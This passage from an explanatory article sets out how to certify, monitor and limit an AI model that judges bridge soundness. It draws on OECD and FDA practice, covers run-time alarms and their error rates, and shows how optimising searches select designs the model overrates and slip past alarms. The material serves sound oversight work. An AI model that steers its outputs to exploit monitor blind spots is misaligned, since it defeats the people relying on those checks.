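| Internal tests | Probe followed damage where damage and maintenance visits differed, and ignored a note that the chief engineer had approved the bridge | Rule out visits and approval as explanations for the reading within the domain |
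| Exclusions | Powered parts, collision damage, designs chosen by a search, any bridge that sets off a run-time alarm | Send these to the engineers |
| Expiry | 12 months, or any change to the model, the records or the definition | Stop using the reading until the tests have been repeated |

The certificate needs two error lines because the forecasts can agree more closely than the verdicts. The decision to close a bridge depends on the verdict, so the director should plan around the 1.3% error rate, which allows about five wrong readings across 400 bridges.

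Even that figure doesn't show how often the model passes unsound bridges, which is the mistake that matters most. Suppose the panel called only 30 of the 600 bridges unsound, and the model passed two of those 30. With so few cases, the model could be passing up to about 20% of unsound bridges (at 95% confidence), so she can't cancel an inspection based on the reading. She should print the result for unsound bridges next to the overall one and list any tests that the model failed or that nobody ran.

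### How regulators limit a model's use

Regulators already approve models for limited uses, although they assess the models' predictions rather than their concepts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has principles for models that estimate a chemical's properties, such as its toxicity, from its structure. Under these principles (OECD, 2004), a model should have a defined endpoint (the property it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of performance and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation. The domain is necessary because these models simplify chemistry and are reliable only for some structures, properties and mechanisms.

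Regulators then learned from experience that a valid model can still give unacceptable predictions. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore has assessors check each prediction as well as the model. The developer defines the model's domain, by any of several methods, and the assessor compares each new substance with it. If the substance is clearly outside the domain, the assessor normally disregards the prediction, but might make an exception when nobody can test the substance in a laboratory and the regulator still needs a number. If the substance is near the boundary, the assessor decides using further evidence, such as how well the model predicts similar substances.

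A substance can fall within every numerical range and still be outside the domain because it belongs to a chemical class the developer excluded. The framework also warns about models that screen molecules for known toxic fragments. Such a model may predict no effect only because it never learned to recognize a toxic fragment in the molecule. The bridge model could similarly forecast no severe cracks for a type of weld missing from its training records, so the director should be particularly careful with reassuring forecasts about unfamiliar parts.

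Under the 2004 principles, a model without a mechanistic interpretation can still be useful. That is reasonable for a regulator who needs only the predicted toxicity. But the internal tests can't be optional for the bridge certificate, because the director wants to rely on the concept as well as the forecasts.

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first states the question it wants to answer, then the model's "context of use", meaning its specific role and scope in answering that question. It next rates the risk, plans the tests, carries them out, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

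The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's two examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home instead of staying in the clinic for 24 hours. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In the other, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch. A wrong volume could still cause serious errors, but the decision relies less on the model, so the risk is medium.

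Under the draft, a company that can't show enough evidence can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls, change the modeling approach, or narrow or abandon the use. The agency takes the first option by keeping its bridge inspections. The draft also recommends that companies test people and the model together if both will contribute to the decision. For the agency, that means checking whether inspectors become less thorough once they know the model has classified a bridge as sound.

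OECD assessors check whether each substance falls within the model's domain, while the FDA would have the company show beforehand that its test data represent the intended use, then monitor the model's performance. An overseer could use both approaches, because someone could use a reading from a bridge within the domain to make a decision outside the certified use, such as approving an overweight truck.

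The FDA's framework is not yet settled policy. The agency's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described the guidance as a draft in mid-2026, although the comment period had closed in April 2025 (Henderson, *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*). In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which are also not binding. The FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer then left, which made the agency's AI plans uncertain, Bilodeau (2026) reported that July in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* Under an executive order, the FDA (2026) now writes "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the final guidance may have a different title.

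### Checking new cases as they arrive

A certificate can be correct when the director signs it and become invalid later because the agency's bridges have changed. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) divide run-time monitors into three types in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* and demonstrate them on software that detects the runway as an aircraft lands. One type checks that operating conditions are as expected, another rejects inputs that differ from the training data, and the third looks for anomalies in the model's internal activity or outputs.

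For the bridge model, the first monitor would compare a bridge's span, material and climate with those listed in the certificate. This is simple and reliable, but it covers only the conditions someone thought to list. The second monitor might catch a record from a faulty gauge. The third might catch a bridge whose record looks ordinary but which the model processes unusually.

The model can also be wrong about familiar cases. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats detecting unusual inputs and predicting a classifier's own errors as complementary tasks. The agency therefore needs some measure of the model's uncertainty as well as a way to detect unusual bridges.

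These alarms are useful but not nearly reliable enough to replace the engineers. The best alarm Mallen and colleagues built for their quirky language models had an AUROC of about 0.95. If an alarm's scores follow bell curves of equal width for familiar and unfamiliar cases, that AUROC means it can catch about 75% of the unfamiliar cases while wrongly flagging 5% of the familiar ones. Suppose 20 of the next 1,000 bridges meet the listed conditions but differ from the tested bridges in some other way. The alarm would catch 15 of them and miss five, and the engineers would also have to check 49 false alarms. If it were set to flag only 1% of familiar cases, it would catch only half of the unfamiliar ones. It could do worse in real use, since rules for deciding when a model should answer have exceeded their promised error rates in unfamiliar settings.

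Alarms that check individual bridges will not detect a change in the mix of bridges. Suppose one type makes up 5% of the original domain, and its disagreement rate is at the 4% limit. If the agency takes over another road network and that type grows to half of the agency's bridges, it alone could bring the overall disagreement rate to 2%, twenty times the certified figure, even though every bridge would still be inside the domain. The director should therefore record the mix in the certificate and recalculate the bound when the mix changes.

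She should also keep collecting blind forecasts. Suppose the engineers make forecasts for 300 random bridges each year, and she suspends the certificate if two or more disagree with the model. If the true disagreement rate is still 0.1%, she has about a 4% chance of suspending it needlessly in any year. If the rate has risen to 1%, she has an 80% chance of noticing within a year. A smaller rise could go unnoticed for much longer.

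### Which tests to repeat after an update

Under the FDA draft, companies would repeat some or all of the tests after a change, depending on how much it affects the model's performance. That is too lenient for a claim about concepts, because two versions can perform equally well but rely on different rules, as McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT did.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights, including after further training | All of them, with a newly fitted probe |
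| Same weights, compressed or run on different hardware | Comparison of the old and new versions; all the tests if they differ noticeably |
| New wording of the question | Forecasts, soundness readings and the probe's tests with misleading cues |
| New type of gauge or record | Forecasts and readings for bridges with the new data; the run-time alarms |
| Wider domain | All the tests, on a separate sample of the added bridges |

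Comparing two versions takes little effort because it doesn't involve the engineers. For yes-or-no readings, the new version's rate of disagreement with the panel can't exceed the old version's rate plus the rate at which the two versions differ. If the old limit was 1.3% and the versions differ on 0.2% of bridges in the domain, the new limit is 1.5%. The comparison doesn't test the model's internals, so it can't replace the internal tests after retraining.

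Repeating the forecast test can also take less work than the first run. If the engineers' concept hasn't changed, their old forecasts are still valid, and only the model has to make new ones. But if the new version was trained on the crack surveys that have since come in, its training data included the outcomes that the engineers had to predict. And if the developer tried twenty versions on the same 3,000 bridges and kept the best, its score will be somewhat too good. Each new test should therefore include some bridges that no developer has seen.

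The director and the developer can agree on the tests before the update exists, which makes it harder to choose convenient ones afterwards. According to Henderson, makers of AI-enabled medical devices can already do this with the FDA, but drug companies have no equivalent option. The device makers use a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the expected updates and how the maker will validate them.

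### When the engineers change their minds

Monitoring the bridges and the model won't reveal a change in the human concept. If the legislature raises the legal load by 10%, the strain readings, cracks and forecasts may stay the same, but some bridges that were sound under the old limit will be unsound under the new one. The probe will still accurately report whether a bridge is sound under the old limit. The certificate includes the year of the legal load so that people can notice when the limit has changed.

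Other changes are more gradual. After a collapse that starts in a hidden weld, engineers may begin to treat missing weld records as a reason to call a bridge unsound, without anyone rewriting the definition. To detect this, the director can ask the panel to judge the same old records every year, mixed in with new ones. People don't always repeat their own answers, so she first needs to measure how many verdicts change when she asks twice within a month. If 2% change within a month but 9% change over a year, the concept has probably shifted, and she needs new verdicts for the probe as well as a new test.

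Engineers who see the model's readings every day for several years may also come to share its mistakes, which would raise the measured agreement without making the model more accurate. To detect this, the agency could keep a few engineers who never see the model's output and watch for a growing difference between their verdicts and their colleagues'. Recruiting engineers from another agency would also work, provided that agency doesn't use the same model.

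### What happens when a system searches for the best option

So far the agency has applied the model to bridges that it already owns. Suppose instead that software generates 1,000 designs for a new bridge, all within the listed conditions, and selects the one with the highest soundness score. If the model and the engineers disagree on 0.1% of designs, and the designs are independent, the chance that at least one is a case of disagreement is

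1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With a rate of 1.3%, a search through only 100 designs would have a 73% chance of including one.

Having such a design among the 1,000 does no harm unless the software selects it. If disagreements were unrelated to the score, the winner would be a design the model and the engineers disagree on only 0.1% of the time. But the model may disagree with the engineers because it overrates a design, which makes the search more likely to select that design. Suppose the scores of ordinary designs follow a bell curve, and each disagreement adds three standard deviations to a design's score. By numerical integration, the winner is then a design they disagree on about 33% of the time. If each disagreement adds five standard deviations, the figure is about 61%, because an overrated design nearly always wins when the 1,000 include one.

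This is a fairly mild example, since the software only picks from designs it drew at random. A program that repeatedly adjusts a design to raise its score is more like the searches Golan and colleagues used to find controversial images. It can produce designs that would almost never appear in a random sample, and the 0.1% bound doesn't apply to those designs. People can have the same effect. If contractors learn that frequent maintenance visits lower a bridge's score, they may schedule fewer visits.

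The model will sometimes be right in these disputes, and the search may have found a good design that engineers undervalue. But the director can't tell this from the certificate, because its evidence comes from cases where the model and the engineers agree.

One remedy is for the software to consider fewer designs. To keep the chance of including any disagreement below 5%, it could consider at most 51 if the disagreement rate is 0.1%, or three if the rate is 1.3%. Limiting the search to 51 designs causes a moderate loss. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 51 designs is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000. Proving a rate low enough to consider 1,000 designs would take about 58,000 random cases with no disagreements.

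The software could also choose at random from the top-scoring 10% of designs, which is called quantilization. On average, one of the 1,000 designs is a case of disagreement. Even if that design always scores in the top 100, the chance of selecting it is at most 1%. The average design in the top 10% is about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so this method gives up more quality than searching through 51 designs. But the 1% limit holds however much the model overrates its mistakes, provided the designs come from the distribution that the director tested.

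The software can also abstain by discarding any design that sets off an alarm. An alarm that catches 75% of disagreements would lower the chance of a disagreement among the remaining designs from 63% to about 22%. This assumes that the highest-scoring disagreements are as easy to catch as the others. If the software can adjust its designs in response to the alarm, it will tend to find disagreements that the alarm misses.

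The simplest safeguard is to show the winning design to the engineers without its score. This will usually reveal any disagreement between their judgment and the model's, and they have to examine only one design. It won't catch mistakes they share with the model, and it stops working if the software keeps submitting designs until the engineers accept one. If they wrongly approve 1% of bad designs, a search that submits 100 bad ones has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The agency should therefore limit the number of attempts and treat a rejection as a reason to examine the search itself.

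If the agency wants to use such searches regularly, the director can measure the model's error on the designs they select. She would run the full search on 300 separate design problems and have the engineers judge each winner blind. If they agreed with the model on all 300, she could certify a disagreement rate of at most 1% for that search's winners. A longer search, or one that can adjust its designs more freely, would need its own test.
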